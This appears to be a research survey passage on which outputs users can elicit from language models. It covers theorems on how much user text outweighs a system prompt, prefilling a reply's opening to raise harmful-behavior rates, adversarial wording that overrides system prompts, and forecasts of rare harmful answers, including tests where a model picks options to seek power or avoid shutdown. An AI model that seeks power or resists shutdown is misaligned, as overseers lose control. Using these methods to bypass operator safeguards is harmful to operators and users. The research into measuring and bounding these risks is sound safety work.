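*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in exact arithmetic, a transformer with random initial weights and a finite context window almost surely gives every prompt a different last vector. It also proves that ordinary training preserves this property, called injectivity. As in Mishra and colleagues' proof about steering, the exceptions form a set of weights with zero volume.

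They also looked for exceptions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They counted two vectors as equal if the distance between them was below one millionth, and found no equal vectors. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.62.

In a second test, they took the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a match. They also found no matches when they stored the weights of several models in 4 or 8 bits.

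"Invertible" here means that someone can recover a prompt from the vectors inside the model. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the vectors matched, and recovered every token of their 20-token test prompts. The method doesn't find a prompt for a desired answer, because a user who wants that answer doesn't know which internal vectors would lead to it.

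Different vectors can also lead to nearly the same behavior. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, sampled 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary prompts and searched for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. The best prompts were often garbled. For "Describe the star formation process", the model's answers to a garbled prompt were closer to its answers to the original (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.4) than were its answers to a readable version suggested by GPT-4 (16.3). If many prompts have the same greedy output, there are far fewer reachable outputs than prompts.

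The proof of injectivity doesn't hold for rounded numbers, and with a long enough context window, some prompts must share a last vector. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible values, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 128,000 tokens. Two prompts that share a last vector can still lead to different outputs later on, because the model also uses the vectors from earlier positions to compute the tokens that follow.

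Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, identify prompts that rounding can merge at much shorter lengths. They prove that if two prompts are identical except that one repeats the final token once more, their last vectors get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, which they call representational collapse. The proof assumes that the effect of a token's position fades with distance.

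The reason is that attention takes weighted averages, and one more copy of a token barely changes the average of a long list. Suppose a layer just averaged the digits in a prompt. The average of 599 ones and one 0 is about 0.9983, which bfloat16 rounds to 1. The average of 600 ones is also 1, so the next layer would receive the same input for both prompts.

Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in two strings of ones, where one string had an extra 1, and compared the vectors in the last layer. At around 50 digits, the difference was already close to the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

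They also tested Gemini 1.5 but didn't measure its internal vectors. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in 0, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first, or when they added a hint to check carefully. These errors fit the theory but don't prove that rounding caused them.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they used different kinds of prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues mostly compared ordinary texts, and in their second test the prompts in each pair ended in different tokens, which directly affects the last vector. Barbero and colleagues chose long, repetitive prompts that differed by a single repeated token.

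Merging two prompts removes at most one greedy output, and only if no other prompt produces it. Collapse is a bigger problem for tasks that depend on the exact number of repeated tokens, such as copying a long string of ones, but a different prompt can help even with these tasks. When Barbero and colleagues put a comma after every third digit, the vectors in Gemma 7B stayed well apart.

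## What changes when part of the prompt is fixed by the operator?

When the operator fixes the start of the prompt, the set of outputs that a user can elicit either shrinks or stays the same. Someone who writes the whole prompt could also write any prompt that begins with the operator's text, and so could elicit every output that the user can.

A proof that some prompt elicits an output doesn't show that users can elicit it when the operator fixes the start of the prompt, because the proof may rely on a prompt that starts differently. Suppose a model repeats whatever follows the first word of its prompt, unless that word is "Quiet", in which case it always answers "No". Someone who writes the whole prompt can make the model output any text that fits in its context window by starting with a different word. If the operator fixes "Quiet" as the first word, users can elicit only "No".

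Fixing the system prompt doesn't change sampling reachability, because with the full softmax every output keeps a nonzero probability after any system prompt. It could only change prompt reachability.

The subset relation also covers only which prompts exist, not which ones a user can find. If a system prompt contains a password, a user may get the model to reveal it. Without the system prompt, the user could still elicit the password by including it in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it, but they would have to know it already.

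### How much text outweighs a system prompt?

Wolf and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with a system prompt, which they call a preset aligning prompt. As in their first theorem, the model is a mixture of a well-behaved part P₊ and an ill-behaved part P₋ with a small initial weight α. A well-behaved system prompt is evidence for P₊, so the user has to outweigh it too. If the system prompt has |s₀| sentences, the theorem guarantees that the user can succeed with a text of this many sentences:

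(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

(The theorem as printed has log 1/δ in place of log 1/ε, but its proof leads to log 1/ε.)

- The first term is the length from Theorem 1, where there is no system prompt.
- The second term offsets the system prompt. A sentence written by P₊ supplies at most β′ of evidence for P₊ on average, and each sentence of the user's text supplies more than β against it.
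- The third term is a margin for a system prompt that happens to contain more evidence than average. The variance of the evidence grows by at most σ² per sentence, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small.
- The final 1 is an opening sentence that shows the bad behavior, because the two parts may hardly differ on other subjects.

For Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimate β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, so β′/β is 1.5 and σ/β is about 0.35. With log 1/α = 24, ε = δ = 0.1 and a system prompt of 20 sentences, the four terms are 1.4, 30, 4.9 and 1, so the guaranteed length is about 37 sentences. Without a system prompt, it is 1.4 sentences.

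| Sentences in the system prompt | Guaranteed length of the user's text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 37.3 |
| 100 | 163 |

The system prompt of 20 sentences could lower the log-odds of the ill-behaved part from −24 to about −723. This would make bad behavior more than 10³⁰⁰ times rarer for a user who adds nothing, but 37 sentences from the user would still reverse the effect, because each adds 20 to the log-odds. The largest ratios that Wolf and colleagues report are 3 for β′/β and 1 for σ/β, which would raise the guaranteed length to about 77 sentences.

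The guaranteed text gets longer roughly in proportion to the system prompt, so the operator gets only finite protection. With the first set of estimates and 20 tokens per sentence, the system prompt would have to fill about 50,000 tokens of a 128,000-token context window before the guaranteed text no longer fit.

### What the theorem assumes about the system prompt

Theorem 2 treats the system prompt as a random sample from P₊, and δ is a probability over that draw. Operators test versions of a system prompt and keep the one that works best, so they may well end up with one of the unusually strong system prompts that the guarantee leaves out. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the guaranteed length from 37 sentences to 82 but still leaves out the strongest one in a thousand system prompts.

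The theorem also requires P₋ and P₊ to remain distinguishable after every text that ends with an ill-behaved sentence. The "Quiet" model violates this condition because, once the operator has fixed that word, P₋ and P₊ would both answer "No" to everything, and nothing the user wrote could shift weight between them. So the theorem assumes that no system prompt can make a model ignore its user.

Wolf and colleagues tested this condition on Llama 2 by putting a neutral passage and one ill-behaved sentence before the text. The divergence between the two models was lower during the neutral passage but rose once the ill-behaved sentence appeared, and β was again about 20. This supports the condition for neutral openings. An opening with instructions to resist ill-behaved text would be a harder test.

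### A measured delay of one sentence

Wolf and colleagues also measured the effect of a system prompt. They used an ill-behaved copy of Llama 2 13B chat to write ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. They then fed these prompts to the original chat model, sampled 32 answers after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each answer was good or bad. Without a system prompt, the model began behaving badly after about three sentences. A default aligning system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

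The formula allows a much longer delay. It adds 36 sentences for a 20-sentence system prompt, and even a one-sentence system prompt adds 3.6. Wolf and colleagues don't state how long their aligning prompt was, so the exact gap is unknown. Some gap is expected because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

Wolf and colleagues' estimate of β′ may also be too high for system prompts. The theorem depends on how strongly text written by P₊ counts against P₋, but they estimated β′ and σ from text written by the ill-behaved copy, as they did for β. Text that shows bad behavior separates the two parts well, whereas an instruction such as "Answer briefly and clearly" could come from either. The lower divergence they found during neutral passages fits this explanation.

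If the mixture describes the model well, a one-sentence delay means the whole aligning prompt supplied only about as much evidence as one sentence of the misaligning text. This result is for one model from 2023, and developers have since trained models specifically to give system prompts priority.

### The model's own replies

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies also become text that the user can't change, and polite ones count as evidence for the well-behaved part. Theorem 3 adds a cost for each reply. With n replies of |a| sentences each, every reply adds

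(β′/β)|a| + (σ/β)√(n|a|/δ) + 1

sentences to the text that the user has to write. For five replies of three sentences each, the Llama 2 estimates give 9.8 sentences per reply. The total is about 50 sentences, or ten per message. If the replies are only one sentence long, the total falls to about 26.

A system prompt of 15 sentences would require only about 29 sentences from the user, even though it is as long as the five replies together. The replies require more sentences from the user because the proof needs a separate safety margin and a separate ill-behaved opening sentence for each reply.

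This calculation assumes that every reply comes from the well-behaved part. That is reasonable early in a conversation, but once the weight has shifted toward the ill-behaved part, ill-behaved replies help the user shift it further. A real conversation may therefore require much less text than the amount the theorem guarantees is sufficient.

### How fixed tokens limit attention

Bhargava and colleagues address the same question without assuming a mixture. Their theorem is about self-attention, which at each position outputs a weighted average of vectors, one from each token. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the user's tokens can reduce the influence of the fixed tokens but can't remove it.

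Let g be the total weight of the fixed tokens at some position before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a single user token can have a weight of at most e^α, then k user tokens can have at most this share of the average:

k e^α / (g + k e^α)

The value of α depends on the lengths of the token vectors and on how much the learned matrices can stretch them.

Now suppose the user wants attention to output a particular vector. The fixed tokens may pull the average in another direction, and the user's tokens then have to cancel the part of that pull at right angles to the target. Let p be the length of this part when the fixed tokens are alone, and let C be the length of the longest vector that a user token can contribute. The theorem proves that the target is unreachable if

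p > k e^α C / g

For example, let g = 1,000, e^α = 10, C = 1 and p = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.01k, so fewer than 50 user tokens cannot produce the target. With 50 tokens, the user has at most 1/3 of the weight. At that maximum, the unwanted part shrinks from 0.5 to 1/3, and the user's tokens could just cancel it.

Doubling the number of similar fixed tokens doubles g, and the user then needs at least 100 tokens. As in Theorem 2, the required text grows in proportion to the fixed text. (A remark in the paper's appendix suggests that a larger g may make targets easier to reach, but the inequality implies the opposite.)

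The bound is often far too loose to be useful because it assumes that a user token can match the fixed tokens as strongly as the matrices allow. If α were 20 instead of 2.3, a single token could have a weight of about 485 million, and the theorem would exclude nothing in this example. Bhargava and colleagues note that the theorem can prove a target unreachable but not reachable.

Even a tight bound on one attention head wouldn't settle what the whole model can do:

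- Under greedy decoding, the user doesn't need an exact vector, only one that gives the target token the highest logit.
- A transformer has many heads and layers, with nonlinear functions between them. Bhargava and colleagues leave their combined effect as an open problem.
- The theorem lets every token draw on every other token, while in a chat model each token draws only on itself and earlier ones. User text therefore can't change the vectors of a system prompt that comes before it. But it does change the vectors of any fixed tokens that come after it, so from the second layer on, those vectors are no longer fixed.

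Their experiments don't fill this gap, because they searched for prompts that came before the fixed passage, whereas a user's message comes after the system prompt. Their success rate of at least 97% in eliciting the actual next token is therefore better evidence of what an operator can do with a system prompt than of what a user can do against one.

### Markers, templates and the start of the reply

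A chat product fixes the chat template as well as the system prompt. The template joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and who wrote it. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the model's reply.

These markers are often special tokens with their own entries in the vocabulary. If a user types the same characters, well-configured software splits them into ordinary tokens, so the user's text never contains a real marker. If 100 of 100,000 tokens are reserved in this way, users can't enter about 63% of all 1,000-token sequences, because those sequences contain at least one reserved token. This includes every sequence that would close the user's turn and open a new system message.

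Because users can't write in the system role, an operator can give the model prompts that no user could have typed. Suppose a model discusses drug doses only when a system message identifies the product as a hospital tool. Users of that product can then elicit answers that users without the system prompt can't. This is consistent with the subset relation, which compares users with someone who controls every token, including the role markers.

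Some templates have no separate system role. Gemma 3's template, for example, puts the system text into the user's turn (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides*). The model then has only the wording and order of the text as cues to which part came from the operator.

The delay that Wolf and colleagues measured may not apply to a product whose users can't enter turn markers. In that experiment, they separated the sentences of the misaligning prompts with Llama 2's turn markers. When they estimated β, they used line breaks instead so that the chat model would keep resisting, and the format apparently made a difference.

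Some developer interfaces also let the caller write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Suppose that, after some prompt, a reply has probability 10⁻⁶ of opening with "Sure", and a reply with that opening has probability 0.5 of showing some behavior. By the chain rule, sampling produces both about once in two million tries. If the caller supplies "Sure", the probability of the behavior is 0.5. Truncation can't exclude the supplied word, because it applies only to tokens that the model draws. Supplying the opening doesn't guarantee the behavior, because the model may still change course in its next sentence.

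Ordinary chat applications generally don't offer this option, and providers can allow it for some models and refuse it for others. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole sequence, so no operator fixes any part of their prompt.

### How well do models keep to the system prompt?

When a system prompt conflicts with a user's instructions, some models nearly always follow the system prompt and others nearly always follow the user.

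Even without a conflict, the position of an instruction matters slightly. In *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of priority, the average score for following formatting rules was 85.9 when the rules were next to the user's request, 83.5 when they were in the system message, and 79.6 when an earlier exchange also came in between. Scores fell further as more of the input conflicted with the system message. *IHEval* attributes another result to training, which usually teaches models to follow the latest instruction when users change their requests. That tendency may also matter here, since it would favor the user over the system prompt, which always comes first.

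*Control Illusion* (2025) goes further and calls the separation of system and user text a failed control mechanism. It also warns that a model may prefer one option, such as writing in English, regardless of which instruction has priority. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), such a preference could be mistaken for obedience to the operator. The model wrote in French when the system prompt required French and the user demanded English, but when the languages were swapped, it again started with a long passage in French.

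Balp-Straffon and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every conflict in both directions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and used programs to check which instruction each answer followed. When given only one instruction, all eight open-weight models followed it at least 94% of the time, whether it was in the system prompt or the user message. When the system prompt and user message conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96%.

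They also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first over the second. Subtracting this rate from the rate at which the model followed the system prompt over the user's message gives the effect of the system role, apart from the effect of coming first.

| Model | Effect of the system role, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
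| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

The near-zero effect for Gemma 3 is plausible, since its template has no system role. In the Llama models, an instruction had less influence in the system prompt than at the start of the user's message. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect increased with model size.

These rates are averages over the test's own messages, so they don't measure prompt reachability, which depends on the best message a user can find. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues made the user's wording adversarial, the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, but Gemma 4 31B still followed it at a high rate. A search for better prompts might get Gemma to break it more often. The tests also cover only single exchanges and harmless matters such as format, word choice and style,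 so models may behave differently when the system prompt forbids something dangerous.

A system prompt can also help when the user doesn't contradict it. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), which tests models on long series of instructions, the system prompt only explained the task. Removing it hurt Gemini 3 Pro's performance the most, while Llama 4 did better without it.

An operator who runs the model can change its activations as well as its text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from the activations which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the conflict alone. Adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model wrote raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. Adding a vector had little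 effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction, so even this didn't give the operator full control.

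## How improbable must an output be before it can be ignored?

An operator can ignore a behavior if it probably won't occur in any answer the system ever gives, or if its few expected occurrences would do little harm. The probability threshold θ therefore depends on how often the system runs and how much harm one occurrence would do. Soatto and colleagues define the θ-reachable set without fixing a value for θ.

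### From the number of answers to a threshold

If each answer shows a behavior with probability p, then N answers contain Np occurrences on average. If the answers are also independent, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

because (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that none of the N answers shows the behavior. For a behavior with a probability of one in a million per query:

| Queries | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
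|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). At a billion queries a day, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per query would occur about 1,000 times daily, but someone who tried 10,000 queries would probably never see it.

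The operator chooses θ based on how many occurrences they can accept. An operator who accepts 1,000 rude replies a day among a billion can set θ at 10⁻⁶. For a behavior so harmful that even one occurrence would be unacceptable, the operator might accept at most a 1% chance of seeing it in a year. θ is then about 0.01 divided by 365 billion queries, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is about 37 million times lower than the threshold for rudeness.

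The threshold θ has to apply to the total probability of a behavior, because the probabilities of many strings can add up even if each is far below θ. For example, 10⁵⁰ harmful strings with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁵ each would together produce about 10,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

Occurrences may also cluster. If a million users send the same query to a model with greedy decoding, either all of them see the behavior or none do. The expected number is still Np, but the formula for the chance of at least one occurrence no longer applies.

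### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and never sees the behavior. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits this result at 95% confidence, set the chance of no occurrences to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a behavior never appears in 10,000 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability p is the solution of (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which is about 0.0003. For n tests, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A behavior that never appeared in 10,000 tests could therefore occur up to about 30,000 times in 100 million queries.

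The 30,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast. A behavior with a rate of one in a million would also go unseen in 10,000 tests 99% of the time, but it would occur only about 100 times in 100 million queries, and we can't tell these cases apart from the test alone.

When an output never occurs in testing, the upper bound on its rate falls only in proportion to the number of tests. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula and applies it to a question that a model failed 8,192 times, where the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%. Showing that a rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without an occurrence, and the test queries would have to resemble those that users send. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to observe.

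### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query can have a small chance of eliciting a behavior even if its first answer is harmless. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For an exact string, they can calculate it from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

Because the softmax gives the string a positive probability under every query, we can compare how close different queries come to eliciting it. A query that gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶ comes much closer than one that gives it 10⁻³⁰, but a sample of answers would show only that both failed.

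Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

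For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line of scores, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
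| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

In this example, a sample of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers would be enough to predict that a million queries will include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in 15.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for larger sets. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

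| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in up to 500,000 queries, from a sample of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Most forecasts were useful, even though the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they can make a developer think a system is safe when it isn't.

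The third forecast, the chance of at least one occurrence, could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, because small chances add up over many queries.

These forecasts were mostly about one exact sentence of instructions, but a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The highest scores still often followed a line. Forecasts of whether some query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

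They also tested behavior that nobody was trying to elicit. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for instance, to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the sample had raised that probability above one half.

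The largest query sets Jones and colleagues used were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. In a related experiment on choosing which of two models to use for writing attacks, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error tended to grow with longer extrapolations.

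### Estimating a rate without waiting for it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a setting where they can check very low rates directly. They draw random prompts from a defined distribution, such as strings of English words in random order, and ask how often the model's greedy output is a chosen token. All the randomness comes from the prompts, so the rate doesn't depend on the softmax giving every token a positive probability.

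"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested transformers with one, two and four layers. The reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions. The tokens chosen for the test came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times, so simple sampling would usually miss the token.

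Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose prompts that elicit the token make up one in a million of the original distribution but one in ten of the new one. About 6,550 of 65,536 draws then succeed. Each success is weighted by 0.00001, the ratio of its original probability to its new one, so the estimate is still about one in a million. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions chooses each token of the prompt independently, and the other changes one token at a time, using gradients much as greedy coordinate gradient does.

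Activation extrapolation works without finding a prompt that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's main version runs the model on ordinary prompts, collects the final vectors and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

If the token needs an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the sample contains about 6.6 of each. They form about 43 successful combinations, so the estimate is one in 100 million. That estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but the true rate is one in 10,000 if they always occur together and zero if they never do.

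Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than activation extrapolation, which beat simple sampling. But importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. It is therefore possible to estimate an output's probability without being able to elicit it.

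The ranking also depends on how the comparison treats an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for a zero estimate, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers wouldn't have those rates in practice. They used a measure that stays finite at zero and left the estimates unadjusted. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no successful prompt and returned zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability.

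Parulekar and Liu add a method that splits a rare event into stages. If each of eight stages has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole event has a chance of one in 100 million, but no single stage is hard to observe. Each stage requires the target token's logit to come closer to the highest logit. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

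Both activation methods can count vectors that no prompt produces, which would make an output look possible when it isn't. The reference values are also uncertain at the lowest rates. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts yield only about four successes, so the standard error is nearly half the rate. All of these results concern single tokens, random prompts and models far smaller than any current chatbot. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence and don't certify that a model is safe.

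Other recent methods deal with whole answers from larger models:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often one query gets a harmful answer. It uses activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model, samples from that version and corrects for the difference.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly move their effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.
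- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and analyzing the errors.

The first of these could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need, and they themselves suggest importance sampling for this. The method is weak when the unsafe version rarely gives a certain kind of harmful answer. The softmax ensures that such an answer has a positive probability under the unsafe version, but if it never appears in the sample, the estimate will be too low.

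### A rate belongs to a decoder

These rates depend on the decoding settings. Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of an exact sentence from the full softmax. If the deployed system uses top-p sampling and this removes one of the sentence's tokens, the true rate for that query is zero. The softmax probability can also be lower than the true rate. If truncation keeps every token of a 20-token sentence, and the kept tokens have a total softmax probability of 0.85 at each step, renormalization makes the sentence about 26 times more likely.

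A test under one sampling setting therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the rate under another. In the earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry", a two-sentence prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 0.018, and top-p 0.95 removes it. A developer who runs 10,000 tests with top-p sees no "Sure" and concludes that the rate is at most 0.0003. That limit is correct for top-p, but a user who samples from the full softmax gets "Sure" at 60 times that rate.

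Tests that use greedy decoding can be even more misleading. If a model gives a harmless token a probability of 0.7 and a harmful one 0.3 after every prompt, greedy decoding never picks the harmful token, while sampling picks it 30% of the time. Repeating a greedy test on the same prompt adds almost no information.

Measured success rates change a lot with temperature. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model write eight programs for each of a set of coding problems. At least one program worked for 33.5% of the problems at a temperature of 1, and for 48.2% at 0.6. The rate of harmful outputs could change just as much. Default temperatures range from 0.15 to 1.0, so a developer should test a model with the settings that users will have, and should test an open-weight model under several settings.

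### A floor of one in a billion

Some samplers can't draw tokens with a probability near or below 10⁻⁹, which seems too small to matter. But suppose a service writes 10¹² tokens a day and a certain token has the same probability at every step. The earlier formula for 32-bit Gumbel noise then gives these daily counts:

| Softmax probability | Expected with exact sampling | Expected with 32-bit noise |
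|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 26 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the most likely token has a probability above about 0.3. With exact sampling, a one-in-a-billion token would appear 1,000 times a day. If 50,000 different tokens each had this probability, the service would produce them 50 million times a day in total with exact sampling, but none with the 32-bit sampler.

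However, the sampler's floor applies to individual tokens rather than whole answers. An answer that depends on three unlikely choices, each with a probability of 0.001, also has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, even though each choice is well above the floor. If answers average 500 tokens, the service gives 2 billion a day, so it gives this answer about twice a day. The floor therefore can't replace an estimate of how often a behavior occurs.

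### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models to reason face the same problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Researchers still disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce.

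A softmax model gives every correct solution a positive probability before training starts, so the exact support can't settle this. Wu and colleagues therefore call a question accessible only if the probability of a correct answer is above a threshold ε under the decoding settings in use. They can't observe that probability directly, so they measure empirical support, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. If the success rate is s, a question enters this set within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula as for rare harmful outputs.

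One study compared trained models with the models they started from, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. The trained model ProRL-1.5B-v2 failed to solve 175 questions that its original model had solved, and solved 48 that the original had not. Both models solved 2,388. Overall, every trained model in the study lost more questions than it gained.

The number of attempts can change which model seems more capable. On a task about counting animals' legs, a related model, ProRL-1.5B-v1, solved 28% of questions in one attempt, while the original model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. Some researchers take such results as evidence that this training mostly draws on abilities the original model already had. ProRL's developers reply that the pattern appears only in areas where the original model was already well trained, and that training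 can add new abilities elsewhere. Wu and colleagues did find three tasks on which the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

Luck explains some of the changes, but probably not the imbalance. If both models have a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. The question then has a 23% chance of counting as lost and the same chance of counting as gained, so luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

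One success in thousands of attempts is also weak evidence of ability. Wu and colleagues include problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 99.97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues warn that their checks may accept a correct final answer without examining the reasoning. With this many attempts, ε is so low that it shares some of the weakness of a threshold of zero.

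They also prove that an idealized version of the training can't cause any losses, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor for each question separately. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a million and the factor is a million, that probability rises to one half. The support stays the same, but a question that was practically unsolvable can now be solved in a few attempts. Real training changes weights that all questions share, which may be why it also loses some questions.

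### Ordinary use and deliberate search

A rate averaged over ordinary queries is a poor guide to how easily someone could elicit the behavior deliberately. Suppose two models each show a harmful behavior once in a million queries on average. Every query to the first model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, while for the second model, one query in a million always produces it and the rest never do. A billion varied queries should produce about 1,000 harmful answers from either model.

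An attacker can exploit the second model much more easily. The first model takes about a million attempts for each harmful answer, whereas attackers can reuse the successful query on the second as often as they like, though they must first find it. Jones and colleagues' forecast of the highest elicitation probability is therefore more relevant to attackers than the average rate, but it assumes that they draw their queries from the same distribution as the test. An attacker who adapts each query to the previous answers can do better.

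A deliberate search isn't a good measure of ordinary risk either. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to come up in normal use and miss failures that do come up.
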